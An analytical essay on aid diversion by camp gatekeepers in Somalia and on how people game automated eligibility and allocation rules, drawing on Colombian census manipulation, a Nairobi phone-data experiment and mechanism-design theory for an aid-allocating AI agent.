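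Biometric registration, which identifies people by fingerprints or iris scans, was already in use before the 2022 drought. So were spot checks, audits and lessons for recipients about their rights, according to the longer text of Lynch's article in Raxanreeb's *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia*. A woman who will have to give up half her money still passes a fingerprint check, because the check only confirms that she is the registered recipient.

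Better registration helps against invented households. WFP commissioned a new register of camps around Baidoa, which listed 45% fewer households in need than the old one. Some of the difference may be people who never existed. But camp leaders who had drawn up the earlier lists felt humiliated, and residents trusted them less once aid fell. The improved method also came under pressure, as security personnel threatened to stop one WFP pilot unless it registered them or their relatives.

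A 2023 mapping exercise counted 72 complaint hotlines run by 58 organisations. But among the people Steets and colleagues consulted who had complained or given feedback, 65% said they had received no response. Requests for aid or information made up 97% of pooled feedback data from 2024, which included hardly any complaints about aid people had received.

In the 2022 survey, 55% of respondents did not know how to complain, which is part of the explanation. Of those who did know, 60% had never complained. Most of this group said they had no reason to, and only 8% mentioned fear of retaliation or of losing aid. In the focus groups, however, most participants named fear as the main obstacle. The 8% figure is probably too low, because saying "I have nothing to complain about" is a safe answer for a frightened person to give a stranger. The focus groups included only 64 people, too few to provide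 a better estimate.

Their accounts show why a phone number wasn't enough. Many residents could reach an aid agency only through the camp leader, who might be the subject of the complaint. Some leaders had armed men who could arrest or beat people. A man without a phone said that neighbours refused to lend him theirs, because the agency would see their number and they might get into trouble. One woman said other residents would stop anyone they saw complaining, for fear of losing their own aid. Majid and Adan heard of a resident in another camp who was similarly told "don't punish yourself and don't punish others".

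Donors have given residents some reason to think that reporting theft puts everyone's aid at risk. Within days of the first press reports, the European Commission confirmed that it had suspended further payments to WFP in Somalia (Baczynska, Reuters), although 80% of the money for current operations had already gone out. In January 2026 the US State Department suspended all aid to the country (Lee, 2026, *State Department suspends all U.S. aid to Somalia*) after an allegation, which the Somali government denied, that officials had destroyed a WFP warehouse and seized food. The US decision had nothing to do with complaints from camps, but a resident who hears such news could reasonably conclude that complaining is risky.

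Software that treated a lack of complaints as a sign of success would therefore give good marks to the camps where people were most afraid. More hotlines would not correct this unless residents could use them without the camp owner finding out. (Secret signals for reporting duress come up in a later section.)

### The dispute over gatekeepers

Some researchers think "extortion" is the wrong word. The best known is Erik Bryld, a consultant who has studied displacement in Somalia for more than a decade. According to U4's summary of his view, camp owners invest in land and facilities that neither the state nor the aid agencies provided, and the payments are their return. He argues that the arrangement can benefit both sides, and that residents who got too little for their money would move to another camp. He had earlier told WUWM (2014) that going through gatekeepers was the only way to reach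 displaced people.

*Informal Settlement Managers* (Rubin, Bryld and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence for this view. It describes camps in Mogadishu where managers provided shelter and security, settled disputes and helped to arrange funerals and emergency transport. The managers consulted committees of respected residents and usually charged 10–15% of the aid. But the researchers interviewed only three managers and nine displaced people, and they had picked managers with a reputation for treating residents well. The study is enough to refute the claim that all gatekeepers are violent and exploitative but, as the researchers accept, it can't show what most camps are like.

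Some of Ibrahim's participants also defended their leaders. In one location, people insisted that they gave a share by choice, out of gratitude to those who kept them safe. Elsewhere, residents accepted the collection because the leaders said they would pass the money to neighbours who had received nothing, though several doubted that the neighbours got it.

In *Powerful networks impose taxes on aid in Somalia*, Thomas and Majid reply directly to Bryld. They point out that agencies calculate a ration as the bare minimum a person can survive on, so someone who gives up half cannot live on what is left. Most people displaced to Mogadishu belong to marginalised groups. Networks from one dominant clan largely control the land, militias and local authorities there, and a family in a dispute with its camp owner may find the police siding with the owner. U4 also cites reports that gatekeepers withheld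 food from women who refused to have sex with them, which cannot be excused as rent.

If residents can leave, a greedy owner will lose tenants to a fairer one, and the payment looks more like rent. Tana, the consultancy that published the study by Rubin and colleagues, tested something close to this in a project that aimed to publicise what different camps charged and provided, so that people would choose the better ones. The project assumed that residents could move between camps, but according to Majid and Adan this assumption proved wrong. Rubin and colleagues also acknowledge that some managers restrict residents' movement to keep taxing their aid. This is a serious problem for Bryld's argument, especially because the evidence comes from researchers sympathetic to it.

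Of the $50 in the example, $20 pays for rent and security, which the woman needs. Another $10 goes to officials and aid staff and buys her nothing directly, except perhaps a place on the list. The remaining $20 goes to the owner and covers the cost of setting up the camp as well as profit. Many residents told Majid and Adan that a cut was reasonable because the owner had helped them when they arrived and had brought aid to the camp. Many others called it extortion, and people in both cities described the system as modern slavery.

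The two sides disagree less about what to do next than their language suggests. Bryld wants agencies to acknowledge the system and improve it. Thomas and Majid propose that agencies sign open contracts with landowners and pay the rent from their own budgets. They also propose a complaint channel independent of everyone who provides services. They regard these measures as only a first step, since landowners would still profit from displacement. Residents in several focus groups wanted their own land so that nobody could threaten to evict them.

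Official reforms have mostly focused on other things. In September 2023, aid leaders in Somalia adopted ten priority actions, which they hoped to complete by the end of that year. By July 2024 they had finished several reviews and mapping exercises and set up a shared record of diversion incidents, but the common biometric register was not yet running. Staff associations and managers had rejected a plan to record agency employees' clans. Steets and colleagues suggest returning to recommendations the first round left out, including investment in housing and property rights for displaced families.

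Larger payments alone would not solve the problem. If a camp owner takes half of each payment, the agency has to send $200 for the woman to keep $100, and the owner's share rises from $50 to $100. Cutting off the camp would end that income, but the woman would also lose the half she keeps. Steets and colleagues cite an estimate that the drought killed 74,700 people in 2022 and 2023, and conclude that tens of thousands more, possibly hundreds of thousands, would have died without the aid.

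## Field data: how people respond to automated eligibility rules

We can't tell from exposed frauds how common manipulation is, but economists have found ways to measure it without catching anyone. Some look for patterns in a programme's data that honest answers would be very unlikely to produce. Others pay volunteers to game a rule, then record how much their behaviour changes.

### Colombia's poverty score

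In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing poor households door to door for a national Census of the Poor. The central government supplied a questionnaire and a computer program that turned about 24 of the answers, on housing, utilities, schooling and family circumstances, into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

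*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed interview records up to 2003 for about 18 million people in towns and cities. In the early years, many residents believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and municipalities carried out far more interviews around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, a suspiciously large number of people had scores just low enough to qualify.

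Without manipulation, almost as many people should score 48 as 47, with no sudden drop at the cutoff, because a single point reflects only a small difference in housing or schooling. Camacho and Conover fitted separate curves to the scores on either side of 47 and measured the gap between them. From 1994 to 1997 the gap never exceeded 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. The unit appears to be percentage points of all the people interviewed that year. This was a large drop, since even the most common scores each accounted for only a few percent of people.

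Several innocent explanations for the break at 47 fail. The roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce a smooth curve, so the formula doesn't favour scores below 47. Colombia's 1999 recession doesn't explain the break either, because household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, show no break at 47 when scored with the same formula. The mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly stable, so officials hadn't simply moved on to poorer ones. Any other explanation would have to account for both the exact position of the break and its timing.

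Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of around 40 million. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified according to the survey data, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is much less certain than the break itself. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the three million needed help. Some may have been poor families whom the formula had wrongly excluded.

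The evidence suggests that officials inflated many of these requests. According to the records, one municipality interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31, with identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had suspiciously similar answers to others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff. Some of these may be honest families in similar homes. Even if all were false, they would make up only about one in seven of the estimated three million manipulated scores, so a search for duplicates would have missed most of the manipulation.

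Recalculating the scores would have caught even less cheating. When Camacho and Conover ran the recorded answers through the formula again, most results matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores had the same break at 47. Most cheats had evidently changed the answers rather than the final score.

The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which is consistent with politicians buying votes with insurance. This pattern held only for interviews in the six months before an election, and it is based on just 132 observations. Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller breaks. In the version published a year later, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the early timing of interviews as strategic and the later manipulation as corrupt.

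The timing makes it likely that releasing the formula caused the manipulation, but the government released it to the whole country, so there is no comparison group of municipalities that never learned it. Around the same time, residents were also discovering that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave politicians another reason to change tactics.

For the second census, which began in 2003, the government adopted a new formula and kept it secret. That didn't end the problem, since Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census too. Secrecy also leaves the sharp cutoff in place, where one point can decide whether a family gets insurance. (In theory, randomising awards near a cutoff removes the incentive to inflate, as Li and Qiu (2026) argue in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*.)

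### Putting a price on faking in Kenya

An experiment in Nairobi had a comparison group, which the Colombian case lacked. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated Kenya's popular digital lenders, which use phone records to decide who gets a loan. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, the app instead paid people according to its estimate of their income, intelligence or general phone activity.

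The researchers recorded each person's normal behaviour in weeks when the app offered no reward for changing it. They then randomly assigned people simple weekly offers, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening. Before the experiment, they had held focus groups to find the best ways to game each behaviour. They discussed these tricks with participants because people facing a real lender would eventually find them.

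The researchers could estimate how hard a behaviour is to fake from how much people changed it when paid. Suppose the app pays *b* cents for each additional text and texting becomes more tiresome the more a person does it, so that *n* additional texts cause trouble equivalent to losing ½*cn*² cents. The person will keep texting until the trouble of one more text outweighs the payment, which happens at *n* = *b*/*c*. The researchers chose *b* and observed *n*, so they could calculate *c*. For each additional cent per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. The same offer for calling different people during working hours raised the number of people called by only half a person.

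A standard rule looks for behaviours that predict income in the original data and gives them weights on the assumption that people will carry on as before. The comparison rule in Nairobi came from LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The researchers' own rule, which they call strategy-robust, started from each person's normal behaviour, added the change *b*/*c* that the rule itself would provoke, and chose the weights that gave the smallest errors after that change. The two rules for guessing who had a high income differed as follows:

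| Behaviour | Cost of faking (*c*) | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

People with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. Calls cost about 17 times as much to fake as texts sent, so the robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and removed almost three-quarters of the weight on texts sent. It still gave texts some weight because a behaviour that is easy to fake may carry information if people fake it to different degrees.

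Gaming does little damage to accuracy if everyone does it equally. If every applicant sent ten fewer texts, a rule designed for this could subtract the effect and rank people as before. The damage comes from differences between people, which were large in Nairobi. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. A rule can't easily distinguish a skilled gamer from a person who has a high income. In the medical-kit example, the order of the queue would not change if every post exaggerated by half, but if one post were accurate while the rest exaggerated, it would lose its place.

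### Results once people knew the formula

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings for looking like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly varied the payment rule and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it got the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed the payment for any combination of calls and texts.

In the 2020 results, averaged over all three characteristics, the standard rule's typical error (the gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid) was $4.00 while the formula was secret and $4.93 once people knew it. The robust rule's error was $4.31 when people knew the formula. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate and the robust rule 9.3% less accurate. Given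 the standard errors, the true losses could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35% for the standard rule and between 1% and 18% for the robust one. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure caused the loss and that the robust rule reduced it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The results for income alone were weaker. With the formula disclosed, the robust rule's typical error was $3.66, against $3.87 for the standard rule, and each figure came from fewer than 100 weekly observations. Phone use was a poor guide to income even before anyone gamed it, and a model with 12 behaviours explained only about 2% of the differences between people. The incentives were also small, because the income rule paid less than a cent for each additional call. People who want a loan or a truckload of medical supplies would probably try harder to game a rule.

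The 23% measures errors in individual payments and the 7% of Colombia's budget measures misdirected spending, so the two can't be compared. Neither would be a sensible forecast for an agent that allocates aid.

Participants who saw only the reward and had to guess the rule tended to guess wrong. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Keeping a rule secret may therefore prevent manipulation for a week or so when people have little to gain. Secrecy worked less well for one digital lender, in a case Björkegren and colleagues take from Bloomberg. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study the lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

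Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining the rule on recent data, but this can fail badly. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the standard rule relied on one informative behaviour that people could easily fake. Once they faked it, retraining removed nearly all its weight. People then stopped faking it, so it looked useful in the next round of data and the rule relied on it again. After 1,000 rounds the rule was still alternating, with errors more than 100 times as large as those of the robust rule. The researchers chose the numbers to show how bad the problem can get, and retraining on all past data instead of the latest round can reduce the swings. The review of aid fraud in Congo advised agencies to keep changing their procedures, which is sound if insiders can't predict the changes, but a rule that always corrects for the last trick is fairly predictable.

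Few organisations could run an experiment like this before deploying a rule, so the researchers also tried cheaper ways to estimate the costs. They asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The respondents underestimated the cost of faking, but their estimates ranked the behaviours quite well, with a correlation of 0.75. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports a more recent test that used survey questions about hypothetical payments. For income, a rule based on the survey answers had a predicted error of $3.64, close to the $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs and better than the standard rule's $3.88. For intelligence, the survey-based rule did no better than the standard rule. These errors are the model's predictions, because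 nobody used the survey-based rules to pay people.

### When exaggeration costs nothing

People in Nairobi had to make calls or stop texting to change their scores, whereas someone who asks for medical supplies only has to type a larger number. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) describes how the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic and allocated it according to what health facilities said they needed. The paper also cites a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. That report recorded concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed, and that unreliable information about demand made it harder to send supplies where the need was greatest.

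This is much weaker evidence than the Colombian or Kenyan data because it is only a concern that states "may have" over-requested masks, not a count of the surplus. A state that expected a surge of patients could also have ordered too many in good faith. But the concern fits the Kenyan model, in which the amount of faking is the reward divided by the difficulty of faking. As the difficulty approaches zero, the amount of faking grows without limit, and the best rule gives the easily faked signal almost no weight. An agent designed this way would largely ignore the word "critical" in a message and rely on signals that are harder to fake, such as the number of ambulances that have arrived at a post.

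If the agent ignores the word, a post that really has critical patients may have no other way to say so quickly. The agent's owner could instead discourage exaggeration, for example by checking some requests afterwards and putting posts that lied at the back of the next queue. This raises *c* in the model, so the agent can give more weight to what people write. The Nairobi experiment did not test such penalties.

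Participants in Nairobi who saw the formula knew exactly what another call was worth. An AI agent that reads messages may have no formula to publish, which makes it harder to game by calculation, but it may be easier to game by trial and error. A Colombian family with a score of 49 could not ask the program which answer had disqualified it from the insurance, but staff at a post can ask an AI agent why it refused a request and send a revised version a minute later. The agent can also ask them how many patients arrived overnight and compare the reply with the first message. Field data on fixed formulas can't show which side gains more from this exchange, because people could not exchange messages with the formulas in Colombia or Nairobi.

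## Theory: inflated requests for scarce supplies

Requesters can easily overstate their need, but the agent's owner decides how the agent responds to larger requests. Economists call an allocation rule incentive-compatible if no requester gains by misreporting its need. Such rules exist for some kinds of need and work without inspectors or penalties, but they require the agent to ignore part of what requesters tell it.

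Suppose an agent has 100 medical kits to divide among three field posts. Post A needs 20 kits, post B needs 50 and post C needs 60, or 130 in total. Only the staff at each post know how many kits it needs. Assume for now that all the needs are equally urgent.

### Sharing in proportion to requests

The obvious rule is to divide the kits in proportion to the requests. If everyone is honest, A gets 15.4 kits, B gets 38.5 and C gets 46.2. Each post receives 77% of what it needs, which seems fair.

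But C can do better by asking for more. If it claims 120 while the others stay honest, it gets 63.2 kits, which is more than it needs, and A and B drop to 10.5 and 26.3. Claiming 105 would get C exactly the 60 it needs. Once C claims 105, B has to claim 125 to get its 50. C then needs to claim 217.5 to keep its 60, B has to answer with 237.5, and so on. The claims never settle, because 100 kits can't meet a need for 130, so some post is always short and can gain by claiming more.

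If all three posts double their honest claims, the shares return to 15.4, 38.5 and 46.2. No post gains anything, but the agent's records now show a need for 260 kits. An owner who used those records to order next month's supplies would buy twice as many kits as the posts need.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found the same instability among shops that order from a supplier with limited capacity. Under proportional sharing there may be no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of orders that no shop could improve on by changing only its own. A shop can then justify any order above its real need. Linear allocation, which cuts every order by the same number of units, has the same flaw.

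Requesters limit their exaggeration if they risk getting everything they ask for. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models retailers who order before they know how much the manufacturer will produce. If output falls short, the manufacturer shares it in proportion to the orders. If output is sufficient, each retailer receives its full order and bears the cost of unsold stock. Even with that risk, the retailers order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

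Buyers inflate their orders mainly when they expect a shortage, so orders swing more widely than sales. The distortion grows as orders pass through intermediaries, because wholesalers inflate orders that retailers have already inflated. If field posts add 50% to their needs and a district office adds another 50% before forwarding the total, a need for 100 kits reaches the agent as a request for 225.

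Lee and his co-authors warn that such orders may have "little or even negative informational value" for planning. A manufacturer can counter false rumours of shortage by telling buyers how much stock there is, but that doesn't help when the shortage is real. Some firms limit how far buyers can revise their forecasts. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to take the goods. That contract wouldn't suit a field post, which can't forecast a battle 18 weeks ahead.

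Another remedy is to ignore current orders and share scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. Lariviere and Cachon's *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* models this practice and shows that retailers push up their sales in slack periods to earn a larger allocation later. A post whose supply depended on last month's consumption would also have a reason to open kits it didn't need. This at least takes more effort than inflating a request, but it wastes kits.

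### A common cap

The uniform rule removes the reason to exaggerate. Each post gets what it asks for up to a common cap, which the agent sets so that the kits just run out. With requests of 20, 50 and 60, the cap is 40, because A gets 20 and B and C split the remaining 80 equally.

C gains nothing by claiming more. Whether it asks for 60, 120 or 1,000, it is above the cap and gets 40. If it asks for 45, it still gets 40, and if it asks for 30, it gets 30. No claim brings it more than 40. The two rules respond to exaggeration as follows:

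| Claims by A, B and C | Proportional shares | Uniform shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 60 (honest) | 15.4, 38.5, 46.2 | 20, 40, 40 |
| 20, 50, 120 (C doubles its claim) | 10.5, 26.3, 63.2 | 20, 40, 40 |
| 40, 100, 120 (all double their claims) | 15.4, 38.5, 46.2 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

In the last row, A's exaggeration does change the result, since A receives 13.3 kits more than it needs. The rule prevents such exaggeration only if A doesn't want the extra kits. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, made this assumption precise by supposing that each participant has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is from that amount, in either direction. The assumption is natural in Sprumont's example, where partners divide a fixed amount of work. It is also reasonable for bulky supplies that a small post would have to store and guard.

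Under that assumption, Sprumont proved that only the uniform rule has all three of these properties: no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do; nobody gets more than their ideal amount when supplies are short; and the result doesn't depend on the participants' names. Other rules, such as a fixed queue, have the first two properties but not the third. If C always came first and A last, C would get 60 kits, B 40 and A none, and no post could gain by exaggerating.

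Treating every post alike can also be unfair, since a hospital that serves 10,000 people would face the same cap as a clinic that serves 500. An owner could set the cap per person served, provided the population figures come from somewhere other than the post. (A post that registers under two names to collect two shares is a problem for the next section.)

The uniform rule also gives up some fairness, even when every post is the same size. When every post reports honestly, proportional sharing gives the worst-served post 77% of its need. Under the uniform rule, A gets everything it needs, B gets 80% and C gets only 67%. C would still get 40 kits if it needed 600, because a rule that gave more to a post needing 600 would also give more to a post that falsely claimed to need that many. But 67% for the worst-off post is better than the 53% that A and B each receive when C alone cheats under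 proportional sharing.

Some economists doubt that inducing honest requests is worthwhile. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, proved that no truth-inducing rule maximises the retailers' total profit in their model. Switching to such a rule can leave both the supplier and the retailers worse off, partly because inflated orders may lead the supplier to build more capacity. Their result concerns profits, so it doesn't settle how to share medical supplies, but it suggests that an agent shouldn't be judged only by how truthful its requesters are. If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, proportional sharing gives the same allocation as honest requests would, and an owner who has another way to forecast demand may not mind the exaggeration.

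### When spare kits have value

If A can sell its spare kits, it wants as many as it can get instead of its ideal amount of 20, so it claims 100. B and C do the same, and the uniform rule gives each of the three 33.3 kits. A uses 20 and sells the other 13.3, while B and C both run short. The agent now learns nothing from the requests and might as well have divided the kits equally without asking.

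A post may want more than it currently needs for reasons other than resale. One that expects a worse shortage next month will want to stockpile, and one that loses kits to an armed group, as Hill post did, will want more than its patients need. In the second case, the larger figure counts as an honest request under the uniform rule because it is the number the post wants.

The uniform rule at least limits the damage. A post that wants unlimited kits can't reduce what another post receives below an equal share, or below that other post's full request if that is smaller. Under proportional sharing, a post that claims 10,000 kits against honest requests of 50 and 60 gets almost all the kits.

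In *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, Massó and Neme identified the largest set of preferences, including Sprumont's, for which some rule can be efficient, treat people symmetrically and give them no reason to lie. No such rule exists outside that set, so an owner who expects resale can't fix the problem by choosing a different rule and has to make spare kits less valuable, for instance by sending perishable supplies or smaller, more frequent deliveries.

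### Requests that arrive one at a time

The agent could set the cap at 40 only because it had seen all three requests. An agent that answers messages as they arrive has to commit kits to C before it knows what A and B will need. A cap of 50 would let C and B take everything before A sends its request, while a cap of 35 would leave ten kits in the depot.

Salamat and colleagues study this problem in sequential allocation. A planner visits requesters in a fixed order and knows how needs are typically distributed, but only each requester knows its actual need. At each stop, the planner announces a rule, hears a request and hands over supplies that it can't take back.

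A requester that needs *d* and receives *x* gets a utility of

*u* = min(*x*, *d*) − *α* · max(*x* − *d*, 0).

Each useful kit adds one point, and each surplus kit subtracts *α*, the overage penalty. If *α* is 0.5, two surplus kits lower the score as much as one missing kit. The penalty must be above zero, so the model excludes profitable resale.

The paper's first theorem describes every incentive-compatible rule that doesn't use chance. A requester cares only about the amount it receives, so the planner is in effect offering a menu of amounts, and each requester will report whatever number gets it the amount it likes best. A rule is incentive-compatible exactly when each requester gets its favourite amount on the menu by reporting its true need. A requester whose exact need is on the menu gets it, one that needs more than the largest amount gets the largest, and one that needs less than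 the smallest gets the smallest.

If the need falls in a gap between two amounts, the requester takes whichever suits it better. Suppose a post can get either 20 kits or 60, and the overage penalty *α* is 0.5. A post that needs *d* kits gets a utility of 20 from the smaller amount and *d* − 0.5(60 − *d*), or 1.5*d* − 30, from the larger. The two are equal when *d* is about 33.3, so a post takes 20 kits if it needs fewer than that and 60 if it needs more. In general, for a gap between *v* and *w*, the switch comes at (*v* + *αw*)/(1 + *α*). With a penalty of 3, it would come at 50, because posts would be more reluctant to take surplus kits.

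A planner might leave such a gap to save kits for later. Posts that need between 20 and 33.3 kits get too few, which leaves more for the next post, but posts that need between 33.3 and 60 get too many. When the penalty is small, the second group covers a wider range of needs than the first, so the gap tends to waste more kits than it saves, and it is better to offer every amount up to a cap.

Salamat and colleagues prove this for two requesters, when the aim is to maximise the average share of need met for the worst-served requester. A cap is the best deterministic rule for the first requester if the penalty is below a threshold that depends on how needs are distributed. The threshold is 1 if large needs are at least as common as small ones, so a cap is best whenever a surplus kit does no more harm than a missing one. The threshold is lower if large needs are rare. A cap is always best for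 the last requester, since no supplies have to be saved for anyone else.

When the penalty is high, a menu with a gap in it can score higher than the best cap. In one example, the penalty was 10, there were enough supplies for 45% of the largest possible single need, and the second requester would probably need a lot. The best cap scored about 0.35, and a menu with a gap scored about 0.37. This small improvement requires a much stranger rule, under which a post that needs 16 kits gets about 7 and a post that needs 17 gets nearly 18. The difference may be larger in other cases, but an owner would need a good reason to prefer the more complicated menu. For cases where a gap helps, the study includes an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal menu without testing every possible one.

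The study also simulated a planner that ignores the incentive to exaggerate. The planner used the rule that would be best for honest requesters, and three requesters submitted whatever reports served them best. Across 1,440 scenarios, the loss of fairness was greatest when supplies were moderately scarce. The fairness score averaged 36.4 percentage points lower than with honest requesters when supplies equalled 40% of expected need, and 34.0 points lower at 60%. The loss was smaller at the extremes because the rule gives little even to large claims when supplies are very scarce, and requesters have no reason to lie when supplies are plentiful.

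An incentive-compatible rule recovered part of the loss. Averaged over all levels of supply, the gain was 12.0 points when the penalty was low and needs were fairly predictable, and 7.9 points when needs varied more. The simulated requesters understand the rule perfectly and always exploit it, so the losses are probably larger than an agent would suffer among real clinics, some of which would be honest. The pattern is therefore more useful than the exact figures, and it suggests that inflated requests should worry an owner most in an ordinary shortage, when a larger claim can still bring much more.

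A further problem arises if the agent learns as it goes. Many allocation programs keep an internal price for each scarce resource and raise it when requests increase. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) finds that requesters can steer these programs by inflating or withholding demand now to change the price they will face later. Its remedy is to freeze the price for long stretches, hold some random rounds and charge the winners. In theory, this performs almost as well as the best methods with honest requesters, but an aid agent can't charge a clinic for bandages. According to the paper, methods that work without money usually need something else, such as prior knowledge of people's needs, a fixed share for each participant or the power to check claims.

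### Urgency and budgets of credits

The uniform rule works because a post can have too many kits. The same reasoning doesn't apply to delivery times, because hardly anyone thinks help can come too soon. If the agent sends the first truck to the post that reports the worst emergency, every post has a reason to make its own emergency sound as bad as possible.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland about single decisions made without money, where people may have any preferences. Under these conditions, only one kind of rule gives no one a reason to lie and also avoids obvious waste. That rule picks a participant at random and gives that person their favourite outcome. For trucks, this amounts to a lottery that ignores urgency. Sprumont's rule avoids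 this limit because it applies only to people who have an ideal amount.

When posts make requests repeatedly, an agent can also discourage inflated requests by letting a post give up its place today in return for priority on a worse day. Suppose an agent can give fast delivery to half of its posts on each of two days, and each post has one token to use for it. On either day, a post is equally likely to have a mild need, worth *L*, or a severe one, worth *H*. A post with a mild need on the first day gets *L* if it uses its token. If it saves the token, its need on the second day will average (*L* + *H*)/2, and even if every other post also saves, it has a one-in-two chance of fast delivery. Saving is therefore worth at least (*L* + *H*)/4. This is more than *L* when *H* is more than three times *L*, so a post with a mild need then does best to wait, whatever the others do.

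An owner could apply the same idea by letting each post use the word "critical" only a set number of times a year. Economists have proved that over enough rounds such quotas make honesty close to the best strategy, but the owner has to know how often each post really has a crisis. If the quota is too small, a post will use it up in a bad year.

In a karma system, which avoids fixed quotas, each participant holds credits that it can't buy or sell, and bids some of them when it wants priority. The highest bidders win and give up the credits they bid, which the system then shares among all participants. Suppose three posts hold ten credits each, and Hill post wins today's truck with a bid of six. Each post gets two credits back, which leaves Hill with six and the others with 12 each. Hill can still call every request "critical", but with fewer credits it will find it harder to win tomorrow.

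*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Everyone started with nine credits. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random and privately told each person how many points a win would be worth to them. This was one point in a mild round and either five or nine in an urgent one, depending on the version of the game. The higher bidder won the points and paid their bid in credits.

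About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. The gains were smaller than theory predicted, mainly because people bid too much in mild rounds. But people whose bids were off by one credit on average still got nearly the full benefit, and those who were off by three or four still gained something. Random allocation is a low standard, and everyone in a group had urgent rounds equally often. The experiment therefore shows that untrained people can save credits for when they need them, but it doesn't show that karma would work among posts with very different needs.

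*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) identifies the scheme that American food banks use to divide donated food as the only real-life example of a karma economy its authors knew of. Food banks bid "shares" for each donation. At the end of each day, the system redistributes the shares that were spent, giving more to food banks that serve more people. Data from the scheme suggest that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce. Food banks are good candidates for karma because they are established organisations that expect to deal with one another for years.

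Many people who need emergency aid, such as villagers whose homes flood once, have no future turn to give up. The theory assumes a large population, participants who plan far ahead and emergencies that strike them independently, so that one post is usually calm while another is in trouble. In an epidemic, every post has its crisis in the same week, and credits can do little more than determine who goes without. The system may also never stabilise, for example when a small group wants only something that hardly anyone else bids for. Its members keep winning with low bids and accumulate credits. Limiting how many credits anyone can hold can correct this.

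Karma's worst weakness for an aid agent is that it doesn't account for lasting differences in need. Where there is one resource and everyone has the same rights to it, each participant ends up with the same share in the long run. A front-line post with emergencies 20 days a month gets fast delivery no more often than a post with emergencies two days a month. Elokda and colleagues defend this as necessary to keep requests honest, because if participants could get more by always being in greater need, everyone would claim to be. The owner can give the front-line post a larger budget, but the post then has a reason to exaggerate whatever figure the owner uses to set it. This is still an improvement, because the owner can review a yearly budget more carefully than an urgent message at night.

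### Lotteries for people near the cutoff

For one-off decisions, randomness can remove much of the reward for exaggeration. Suppose an agent scores each applicant's need from 0 to 100 and helps everyone who scores at least 50. Applicants can raise their scores by hiding assets or collecting false letters, and each extra point costs them a tenth of what the aid is worth to them. Anyone whose true score is between 40 and 50 has a reason to cheat, because the aid is worth more than the cost of reaching 50.

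Suppose the agent replaces the cutoff with a lottery in which the chance of aid rises evenly from zero at a score of 45 to certainty at 55. An applicant with a true score of 48 has a 30% chance. Faking five more points would raise it to 80%, but the extra 50 percentage points are worth exactly what the faking costs. If the chance rose slightly more slowly with the score, cheating would lose money.

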